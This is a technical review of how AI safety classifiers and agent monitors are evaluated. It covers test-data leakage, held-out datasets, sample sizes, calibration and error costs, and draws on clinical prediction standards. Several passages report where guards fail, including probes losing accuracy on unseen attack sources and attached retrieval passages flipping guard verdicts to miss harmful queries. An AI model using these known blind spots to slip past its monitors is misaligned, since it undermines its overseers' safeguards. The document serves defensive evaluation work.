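The simplest way for test data to leak into training data is through reused prompts. Developers train and test on public datasets, and Narendra notes that many attack collections take their prompts from a small number of earlier ones. Datasets with different names may therefore contain the same prompts. The same problem occurs in biomedical research, where *bioLeak* (2026) found near-identical samples in different public studies, so holding out a whole study did not guarantee independent test data.

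In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) checked their own guard for leakage and found that at least 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, one of their benchmarks, overlapped with their training data. They also flagged a guard from NVIDIA whose training data came partly from Aegis-2.0. That guard had the highest F1 of the fifteen they compared on Aegis-2.0 prompts, at 0.87, but four others had 0.86, so a slight advantage from leakage could have put it first.

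The share of overlapping prompts doesn't show how much a score is inflated, so Oblakov and colleagues also rescored their own guard on the affected benchmarks, adjusting for the overlap. Developers who find an overlap should do the same and publish both the original and adjusted scores.

Overlap is harder to find when examples have been paraphrased or translated. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27.1% of a set of Russian prompt injections overlapped with their training data, but they measured little overlap for an English set translated from the same originals. They warn that the low English figure does not show that the set is independent of the training data, because their search compared text within one language.

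Developers can also cause leakage by rewriting examples to enlarge a dataset before splitting it. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) examined a dataset built this way. A search for shared wording flagged 29% of the 26,228 test records as near-copies of other records. Of the 18,606 that passed, 30% still came from the same original posts as training records. The remedy was to split the original posts first and add rewrites only to the training data.

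A detector can also gain an unfair advantage without seeing any test case in training. Many safety datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. If the same datasets supply both the training and the test data, a detector that recognises the source can infer the label from it. The JPEG headers revealed the label in the same way in Singh and colleagues' face images.

### Leaving out whole datasets

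Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a malicious-prompt detector's performance depends on having seen the test sources in training. The detector was a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. Two datasets used the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six a mixture.

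Fomin first used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset into both training and test data. The second method was leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Remove one of the 17 datasets.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Use that probe to score the prompts in the removed dataset.
4. Put the dataset back and repeat the process for each of the others.
5. Combine the scores from all 17 rounds and calculate the AUROC.

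The probe's AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the chance that a random malicious prompt scores lower than a random harmless one rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets did not reveal this problem. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.997, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

Probes on three other models had similar or larger gaps.

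| Watched model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUROCs in the last row give a gap of 16.9.) The four probes had AUROCs within 0.003 of each other in cross-validation, but differed by as much as 0.091 on unseen datasets. Cross-validation, the usual test, would therefore have given a developer almost no help in choosing between them.

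#### Why the scores fell

Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Datasets with a single label don't fully explain the gap, because accuracy on five of the mixed datasets still fell by 12.5 points on average when the probe had not trained on them. Fomin also found features that seemed useful only because of particular datasets, but removing them barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts caused the gap.

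Seven attempts to fix the problem made little difference.

| Attempted fix | Change on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give smaller datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
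| Balance malicious and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Delete the features that depend on particular datasets (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The second attempt raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on a set of attacks on agents by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so developers can't simply delete one and keep the other. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so a better-tuned version of one of these methods might work.

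#### How far to trust the 0.912

The combined AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Combining the scores could therefore explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the AUROC within a single mixed dataset was as low as 0.655.

Other features of the study probably inflate the results on unseen datasets. About a tenth of the prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, and leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies from the others. For the models other than Llama, Fomin also chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, which question 4.6 is meant to detect.

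Results varied widely between unseen datasets, even for the same kind of harm. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks on agents, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. One outside dataset is therefore not enough to show whether a detector works on new sources. This also applies to the failed transfer in Abbasi and colleagues' study.

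Leave-one-dataset-out testing is still internal validation, because all 17 datasets belong to the development data. It tests a way of building detectors by using 17 probes, each trained without one of the datasets. A company would release a detector trained on all 17, and that detector needs to be tested on a new source. Fomin acknowledges that the method also doesn't test attackers who adapt to the detector.

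Training 17 times is practical for a probe, which takes minutes to train, but could take too much compute for a large guard model. A developer can instead set aside a few whole datasets and train once. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), for example, trained its jailbreak detectors on four sources and tested them on five others. Developers should set aside harmless sources as well as attacks, or the test won't measure how often the detector flags unfamiliar harmless text. Narendra leaves out one harmless source and one attack source at a time and tests every such pair.

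### What contamination checks can rule out

Neves and colleagues report a sign of contamination (test material in the training data) in a widely used detector from ProtectAI. Its F1 was 1.000 on their 50 prompts, which overlap with public attack data, but 0.000 on the 200 benchmark prompts. They conclude that the detector had memorised known attacks and could not generalise.

A simpler explanation is that the 100 harmful prompts in that benchmark are plain requests for harmful help, while ProtectAI's detector is built to flag prompt injection. In Fomin's tests, the same detector flagged none of the plain harmful requests, 73.6% of jailbreaks and all the attempts to extract a password. It would therefore score about zero on the benchmark whether or not it had memorised anything. To test for memorisation, Neves and colleagues would need new prompt injections that differ from the old ones only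 in wording.

*StepGuard* reports a more careful check of its agent monitor. The researchers matched each test case to the most similar of their 7,000 training examples. They scored similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning, with 1 as the closest possible match. On all five benchmarks, at least 99.7% of the user instructions had no training example scoring 0.90 or higher.

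The descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. On one benchmark, 29% had a match at 0.90 or above. The researchers removed 186 of the 3,000 examples used in the first stage of training because their tools were too similar to those in the benchmarks, then retrained the monitor. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so the shared tools had probably not inflated the scores.

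This is good evidence that StepGuard did not succeed by memorising copies or close rewordings of the test instructions, but weaker evidence that it did not rely on looser paraphrases. On one benchmark, a quarter of the instructions had a similarity of at least 0.80 to a training example, and the score alone doesn't show whether those pairs describe the same task. Narendra treats 0.85 as a strong paraphrase, but scores from different similarity models aren't directly comparable. The best way to check would be to read a sample of the closest pairs.

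The check also can't detect when training and test data share a design. StepGuard chose the types of risk in its training data by following ATBench, one of its test benchmarks. The monitor could benefit from having trained on those types of risk even if no training instruction resembled a test instruction.

Paraphrases of test items in training data can raise benchmark scores substantially. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that every item in one coding benchmark had at least one training example that posed the same problem in different words. None of the standard methods they ran for removing contamination caught more than 6.5% of these pairs. When they trained models on data in which about four examples in 10,000 were paraphrases of items from a reasoning benchmark, accuracy on other items from that benchmark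 rose by 10 to 11 points. Gains from this kind of training mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks.

These were coding and reasoning tests, so the effect on safety classifiers could be larger or smaller. But developers who say only that they "removed duplicates" give readers very little information. They should name the method, the similarity cut-off and the datasets they compared.

### When nobody can search the pretraining data

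Guard models usually start from a language model that another company trained on undisclosed text. StepGuard, for example, starts from a Qwen model, and its leakage check covers only the examples added afterwards. Guard developers can fairly object that they can't audit data they have never seen. *Gaperon* (2025) likewise notes that when a model's training data is closed, outsiders can only trust its developers.

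PROBAST+AI already allows for this, because assessors can answer "no information" and rate the risk of bias as unclear. That rating doesn't imply that the developers did anything wrong, but it means they can't claim the test was free of leakage. Developers can reduce the uncertainty in other ways.

It is best to test on material that did not exist when the base model's developers collected their data. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends such test sets, along with unpublished variants of existing ones, because contamination and real improvement look the same in the usual training measurements. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes other researchers' use of regularly updated benchmarks and of private test sets that developers can access only through a server.

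After training its monitor, StepGuard drew 100 agent traces from an outside NVIDIA dataset and checked each label by hand. It did not use the traces to tune or select the monitor, whose accuracy on them was 82% (95% confidence interval roughly 73% to 88%). This small test is better evidence of how the monitor handles new sources than another thousand cases like its training data.

A low score on new prompts does not prove contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. The paper suggests contamination may be the cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

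Developers who only want to know whether a new training method helps can compare two guards built from the same base model. Any test data the base model has already seen affects both guards, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues used this design for models whose training data isn't public. The design doesn't help a buyer compare guards built on different base models.

Developers can miss leakage even with full access to their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of one reasoning benchmark's test set there word for word. The developers had tried to remove such overlaps and had reported scores on that benchmark. They have since corrected the error, which outsiders could not have found if the data had been closed.

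### How many test cases are enough

Even a test with no leakage can be too small. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless messages, its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 cases with no false alarms give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

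A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million harmless messages a day. If one message in a thousand were harmful and the detector caught 90% of the harmful ones, slightly more than half of its alerts would be false. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, the developers would need to test the detector on 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

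Assessors answering question 4.2 should look at harmful and harmless cases separately. Detector A's test set has 10,000 messages. The 9,900 harmless ones are enough to place its false positive rate between about 4.6% and 5.4%, but only 100 are harmful, so its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, and in safety datasets they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 harmless messages are really 300 messages, each in ten versions. If the detector always treats all ten versions alike, the developers have tested only 300 separate cases, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the versions are only partly alike, the effective number of cases is

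effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each message and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on them. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 messages are worth about 545, and the bound is about 0.55%.

Such clusters are common. The 42,899 test examples in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) come from 1,400 source items, which the researchers ran through four language models, four attack techniques and two temperature settings. *Beyond AUROC* found an extreme case in a public collection of attacks, where the prompts shared one request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. A detector could catch all of them by recognising that request, so the researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests.

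Oblakov and colleagues report 475 false alarms on 3,599 harmless prompts, a rate of 13.2%. Those prompts appear to be about 450 originals, each disguised in eight ways, such as typing with the wrong keyboard layout. The 95% interval would be about 12% to 14% if all 3,599 prompts were independent, and 10% to 16% if there were only 450 independent cases. The correct width is probably in between, because some disguises caused many more false alarms than others.

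Developers should report the number of original prompts as well as the total number of prompts, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related prompts. Resampling doesn't work if there were no false alarms, because every new sample will also have none. In that case, dividing three by the number of original prompts gives a cautious upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

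## Calibration, thresholds and the cost of errors

With enough independent test cases, developers can precisely estimate a detector's recall and false positive rate, but those two figures describe its verdicts at a single threshold. Many detectors also return a score between 0 and 1, which buyers tend to read as a probability. That reading is safe only if the detector is well calibrated. AUROC measures a different property, discrimination, which is how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

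A detector can discriminate perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose one scores each of the 100 harmful messages in detector A's test set at 0.70 and each of the 9,900 harmless ones at 0.60. Its AUROC is 1, and with a threshold of 0.65 it would make no mistakes. But if the scores were true probabilities, the set would contain about 6,010 harmful messages instead of 100, and at the common threshold of 0.5 the detector would flag every message. Conversely, a detector that scores every message at 0.01 matches the overall rate of harm but can't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

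*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two heart-risk models on 2 million British patients. The models had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A doctor who chose by AUROC would therefore use NICE Framingham and treat nearly twice as many men.

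### How a guard model produces a probability

A guard model writes its verdict one token at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Developers take the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the verdict belongs, ignore all the others, and convert these two into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of harm = e^(unsafe logit) / (e^(unsafe logit) + e^(safe logit))

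If the "unsafe" logit is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses the same calculation for models that predict whether a guard's verdict is correct. The probability shows how strongly the trained model favours one word over the other, but nothing in the calculation ties it to how often such messages are harmful.

Outsiders can't always measure a model's calibration. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) could not measure it for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because neither company's interface returned token probabilities. Researchers can instead prompt a model to state a probability, but this is a different quantity from a token probability, and a release should specify which one it reports.

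*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) derives the probability differently. Its guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a message and estimates how likely the hidden words are if the message is unsafe and if it is safe. If s is the unsafe log-likelihood minus the safe one, the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). This conversion assumes that harmful and harmless messages are equally common, which is far from true of most traffic.

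### Measuring calibration

A calibration plot has the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of harmful cases on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated detector stays close to the diagonal. Collins and colleagues recommend drawing a smooth curve through the individual cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise curve. Detector A's test set has only 100 harmful messages, so its developers would do better to report two summary numbers, the calibration intercept (a) and slope (b). They come from fitting this equation, where p is the stated probability and P is the actual one:

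log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

A perfectly calibrated classifier has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predicted probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a stated 99% means 91%, and a stated 1% means 9%. The underestimate is probably more dangerous for a safety team, because about one in eleven messages that look almost certainly harmless would be harmful.

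Statisticians fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept to find out whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. A negative value means the detector's probabilities are too high overall. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* reports both this intercept and the one estimated together with the slope. The two can differ when the slope isn't 1, so developers should say which one they report.

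The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with y = 1 for a harmful case and y = 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score depends heavily on prevalence. The useless detector that gives every message a probability of 1% would get an excellent-looking score of 0.0099 on detector A's test set.

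AI researchers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the cases into bins by stated probability, usually ten, and average the gaps between the stated and observed rates, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed rate − average stated rate|

Van Calster and colleagues advise against an older calibration test, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, partly because it groups patients artificially and doesn't show what type of miscalibration a model has. They don't discuss expected calibration error (ECE), but both criticisms apply to it. An ECE of 10% could come from probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme, and each needs a different correction.

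ECE can also be low when the probabilities assigned to alerts are badly wrong. Suppose detector A assigns a 90% chance of harm to each of its 585 alerts and 0.1% to every other message. Only 15.4% of the alerts are correct, so their probabilities are about 75 percentage points too high. But alerts make up only 5.85% of the messages, and the other probabilities are almost exactly right, so the ECE is just 4.4%.

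Many AI papers calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from the detector's confidence in its verdict instead of from the probability of harm, which lets errors cancel out. For example, a detector might give 100 messages a 90% chance of harm when 80 are harmful, and another 100 a 10% chance when none are. It overstates the risk in both groups. But its confidence in each of the 200 verdicts is 90%, and 180 of them (90%) are correct, so this version of ECE is zero.

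ECE still has some value. The vancomycin study reports it alongside the slope, the intercepts and a smoothed curve, and detector developers could do the same with scores they already have.

### Balanced training data and recalibration

Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples because harm is rare in real traffic. Lek and colleagues, for example, used 20,000 of each. A detector trained this way may learn probabilities that would be right if half of all messages were harmful.

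If harmful and harmless messages each look the same in both settings, predictions can be corrected for a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% by dividing the odds of harm by 99. A predicted probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) then becomes 8.3%, and 99% becomes 50%. Developers may not notice the miscalibration if their test set is also balanced.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested three ways of balancing medical data before fitting logistic regression models, by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones or generating artificial rare ones. All three made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome, and none raised the AUROC. Balancing improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity at the default threshold, but moving the threshold without balancing gave similar results. Guard models are much more complicated than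 logistic regression, and some may need balanced data to learn rare harms at all, so the risk of overestimation is a reason to recalibrate them after training rather than to stop balancing.

Under item 13 of TRIPOD+AI, authors who used methods to handle class imbalance should report why and how they did so, and whether they then recalibrated the model or its predictions. PROBAST+AI has assessors check that developers who used such methods recalibrated. A guard model's developers could report this in one sentence, giving the share of harmful examples in the training data and any correction they applied.

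The right correction depends on how the probabilities are wrong. Temperature scaling, a common method in machine learning, divides the log-odds by one constant. This can fix probabilities that are too extreme, but it leaves a predicted 50% at 50%, so it can't undo the effect of balanced training data. Logistic recalibration can correct that effect because it fits an intercept as well as a slope to new labelled cases.

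Testing a model's calibration on new cases is also safer than inferring it from prevalence alone. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries, developed on 5,677 patients, of whom 31% had the condition. Researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, of whom 44% had the condition. The model overestimated risk there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the difference in prevalence alone would lead one to expect an underestimate. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck data improved its calibration.

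### How well calibrated current detectors are

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guard models on seven public test sets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE.

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
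| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Log loss is the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label), so it penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A guard that always gave a probability of 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 has a much higher log loss than that but a better ECE than Qwen3Guard, so a buyer who compared only ECEs would miss how poor its log loss is.

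Lek and colleagues also count confident errors, meaning wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard has a low rate and Qwen3Guard a substantially higher one, but the paper shows these rates only in a chart. A table would be more useful, since a team that automatically blocks high-scoring messages will act on these errors.

LLaDA-Guard's lead is less secure than the averages suggest. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven test sets, and on the OpenAI Moderation set its ECE was 16.0%, against 7.1% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison includes no calibration slopes or intercepts, so a buyer can't tell whether the predicted probabilities tend to be too high or too low.

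ECE also varies with how researchers run a model. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5%. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode, which may explain much of the gap, because the two papers' F1 scores for the model also differ by about 13 points. Papers should therefore report the mode, the prompt and the method of extracting the probability with any ECE.

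#### Scores with nothing in between

Nearly all the scores from the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* were zero or one. Ties like these can explain why it lost most of its recall when its false positive rate was limited to 1%. Suppose detector A, which has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, gave a score of exactly 1 to everything it flags and 0 to everything else. Its false positive rate could then only be 5% or zero. The only way to reach 1% would be to act on a random fifth of the alerts, which would cut its recall to 18%.

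Running the reasoning guard several times on the same text and counting the "unsafe" verdicts would probably do little to make its scores finer, because two runs gave different verdicts only 2.5% of the time.

The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, doesn't write out any reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Abstaining on the least confident half of cases lowered its error rate on the cases it did classify from 17.2% to 5.5%. The paper attributes this to calibration, but the result depends only on the order of the confidence scores, which temperature scaling doesn't change. The paper also doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at a false positive rate of 1%, so the comparison between the two guards is incomplete.

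#### A threshold that didn't transfer

Pham and colleagues studied what happens when developers choose a threshold on familiar data and use it elsewhere. They trained a small guard, UniGuard, on 1,000 safety cases, many of which they rewrote in several formats, such as a chat or an agent trace. During training, they compared the guard's confidence on one version of a case with how well it did on the others, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. They also trained a version without this penalty.

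Each version decided a case only if its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise referred it for review. Pham and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out cases so that each version would decide at least 80% of them. They then applied the same thresholds to three new benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Decided without the penalty | Decided with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% |
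| DynaBench | 41% | 76% |

If a company staffed its review team for 20% of cases, the version without the penalty would send the team about 58% to 66% of cases, and the full version would send 22% to 27%. Pham and colleagues also fitted ordinary temperature scaling to their own data, but its ECE on the new benchmarks was still between 12% and 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the full version.

The version without the penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it decided (87.5% against 75.0% on ATBench), but that doesn't make it the better guard, since it decided fewer than half as many cases as the version with the penalty. Over all cases the two versions had almost the same F1, so resetting the threshold on a few hundred labelled cases from each new source might have fixed most of the problem, though Pham and colleagues did not test that.

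#### A study that reports slopes

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to clinical practice. It tested five "decision models", which return only a probability for each possible verdict, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The models had to detect five types of error, such as false facts and ignored instructions. They produce the same kind of output as safety classifiers, though they are not safety classifiers themselves.

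The calibration slope was below 1 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and error type, so the models were usually overconfident. Three models had median slopes between 0.54 and 0.58, and gpt-6-luna had a median of 0.44. The median was 0.36 for gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked to state its own probabilities. It made 69% of its errors with a confidence of at least 90%.

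The remaining decision model, clef, had a median slope of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but an average ECE of at least 8%. Probabilities can be too high or too low overall even when the slope is good, so studies should report the intercept too.

Differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and differences between models for 15%. A calibration figure from one benchmark may therefore reflect the benchmark more than the detector. Faulkner and colleagues found something similar when they tested their models on 13 datasets, each held out of training in turn. The scores still ranked the guards' verdicts usefully, with an AUROC of up to 0.78, but the best ECE was 20.6%. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the scores as probabilities on new data.

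### Putting a price on each error

Whether a detector is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which measures of calibration don't show. Medical researchers weigh the two kinds of error in a single measure called net benefit. The user has to make one judgement, which is the threshold probability p at which they would be equally willing to act or not act. For a safety team, p is the chance of harm at which blocking a message and letting it through seem equally bad.

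*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* explains p as an exchange rate, in which one missed case is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. At p = 10%, a missed harmful message is as bad as nine false alarms, and at p = 2% it is as bad as 49. With n messages, TP correct alerts and FP false ones,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a team is choosing between detector A and detector B, which has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. On the same 10,000 messages, detector B catches 70 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 99 false alarms, while detector A catches 90 and raises 495. At p = 10%, their net benefits are:

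- Detector A: 90/10,000 − (495/10,000) × (1/9) = 0.0035
- Detector B: 70/10,000 − (99/10,000) × (1/9) = 0.0059

Detector B is better because detector A's 396 extra false alarms outweigh its 20 extra catches. At p = 2%, detector A is better. The results are easier to read when multiplied by 10,000, which gives the number of harmful messages caught minus a penalty for false alarms.

| p | False alarms as bad as one miss | Detector A | Detector B |
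|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 80 | 68 |
| 5% | 19 | 64 | 65 |
| 10% | 9 | 35 | 59 |
| 20% | 4 | −34 | 45 |

The two are equal at p = 4.8%. At 20%, detector A is worse than having no detector, which has a net benefit of zero. In general, a detector is better than nothing only if its precision is higher than p. Since precision falls as harm gets rarer, the best choice also depends on prevalence. If only one message in a thousand were harmful, detector A would be slightly worse than nothing even at p = 2%, but detector B would still be useful.

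Detectors A and B could also be the same detector at two thresholds, in which case the table shows which threshold to use. If the detector's probabilities are well calibrated, the team can set the threshold at p. Otherwise they have to try several thresholds on labelled data and pick the one with the highest net benefit.

#### Choosing p

A safety team can choose p by asking how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more harmful message. If reviewing an alert takes five minutes and the team would spend about four hours to find one more attempted data theft, it would accept roughly 49 false alarms, so p is 2%. The team will choose a lower p if an alert only sends the message to a second classifier than if it closes the user's account. It should also choose a much lower p for a request about nerve agents than for an insult, so using one p for every category makes little sense. Net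 benefit treats all misses as equally bad, which is another reason to calculate it by category.

People will disagree about p, and a developer can't know which value each customer would choose. Clinical researchers therefore plot net benefit over a range of values, called a decision curve, and include lines for treating everyone and treating no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses a range of 5% to 50% for opioid misuse. Detectors of severe harms would need a range that starts well below 5%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". A team can then find its own preference on the chart and see which detector has the highest net benefit there.

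Developers who weight errors without stating the threshold probability, p, can easily be misunderstood. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. If that weight applied to individual messages, p would be 91%. If it applied to the two error rates at a prevalence of 1%, p would be about 9%, because harmless messages are 99 times as common as attacks. A team using the 9% threshold would accept about ten false alarms to stop one attack, while a team using 91% would give priority to avoiding false alarms.

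### Does a detector that only blocks or allows need calibration?

Some developers will object that calibration doesn't matter for a detector that returns only a verdict, and they are partly right. The detector that scored harmful messages at 0.70 and harmless ones at 0.60 would separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.65, and recalibrating it would not change any verdict if the threshold were adjusted to match. Faulkner and colleagues recommend setting thresholds from tested rankings or error rates when the probabilities are unreliable.

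A detector of this kind can do without calibration if its developers chose the threshold on data that resemble the buyer's traffic, nobody uses the score for anything else, and the buyer accepts the trade-off between errors that the threshold implies. The developers should then publish the threshold, how they chose it, and the resulting recall and false positive rate. A buyer can still calculate net benefit from these two rates together with the prevalence and p.

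Many detectors don't meet these conditions. Buyers often want to set their own threshold, and a team that refers uncertain cases to reviewers needs to know how many such cases to expect. Anyone who combines scores from several detectors needs a score of 0.6 to mean the same thing in each, but the best threshold for Fomin's probes ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

A fixed threshold implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. *Shieldstral*, for example, uses a threshold of 0.5. If a detector's probabilities are correct, this threshold treats the two errors as equally bad. If the probabilities instead reflect training data that was half harmful, and only 1% of real traffic is harmful, a score of 0.5 means a 1% chance of harm, so the same threshold accepts 99 false alarms to avoid one miss. A buyer who doesn't know the detector's calibration can't tell which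 of these policies the default setting represents.

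## Performance across watched models, languages and user groups

When Pham and colleagues moved a guard to new benchmarks without changing it, its threshold sent far too many cases to reviewers. Customers often make much bigger changes, such as attaching the detector to a different model, serving people who write in other languages and dialects, or letting users paste in whole documents.

Hospitals face the same problem when they adopt a model that someone else developed. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors describe how they handled differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals or countries (item 12d) and report any differences they examined (item 23b). They also report results for key subgroups (item 23a) and any steps they took to make the model fair (item 14), by which Collins and colleagues mean that it does not discriminate on grounds such as age, ethnicity or socioeconomic status.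 They state whether the outcome was assessed in the same way across groups (item 8a) and give the demographic characteristics of anyone who judged it subjectively (item 8b). For a detector, those people are the annotators, and if none of them speaks a dialect that appears in the test set, some of the "correct" labels for that dialect may be wrong.

PROBAST+AI has no separate fairness domain. Moons and colleagues instead build fairness into the questions throughout the tool, including those about the model's inputs.

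### Are the inputs the same in testing and in use?

Medical researchers apply the four questions in the predictors domain to measurements such as blood pressure. A detector's input is usually text, but the same mistakes are possible.

| PROBAST+AI question | How a detector study could fail it |
|---|---|
| 2.1 Did researchers define and assess predictors similarly for all participants? | The guard receives the earlier conversation for some messages but not for others |
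| 2.2 Was any preprocessing similar for all participants? | Testers cut long messages to fit the guard's input limit, and most of the long ones are harmless |
| 2.3 Did researchers assess predictors without knowing the outcome? | Testers tidy the formatting of harmful messages only |
| 2.4 Were the predictors available at the time of intended use? | A monitor that must approve commands before they run is tested on traces that include the results |

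Question 2.4 matters most for output guards and agent monitors. A guard that scores finished responses may do worse when it has to classify a response from its first fifty words. If a study's inputs were consistent but differ from what the assessor's own system would supply, the difference counts against the study's applicability.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a common source of such differences. In this design, an application looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdict. It ran five guards on 6,795 harmful queries, both with and without five Wikipedia passages attached to each query. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models with a safety prompt.

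As input guards, the five classifiers changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of queries, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points. One passage was enough to cause most of the changes. She and colleagues tried two remedies, more reasoning and a prompt that explained the added context, but neither helped much.

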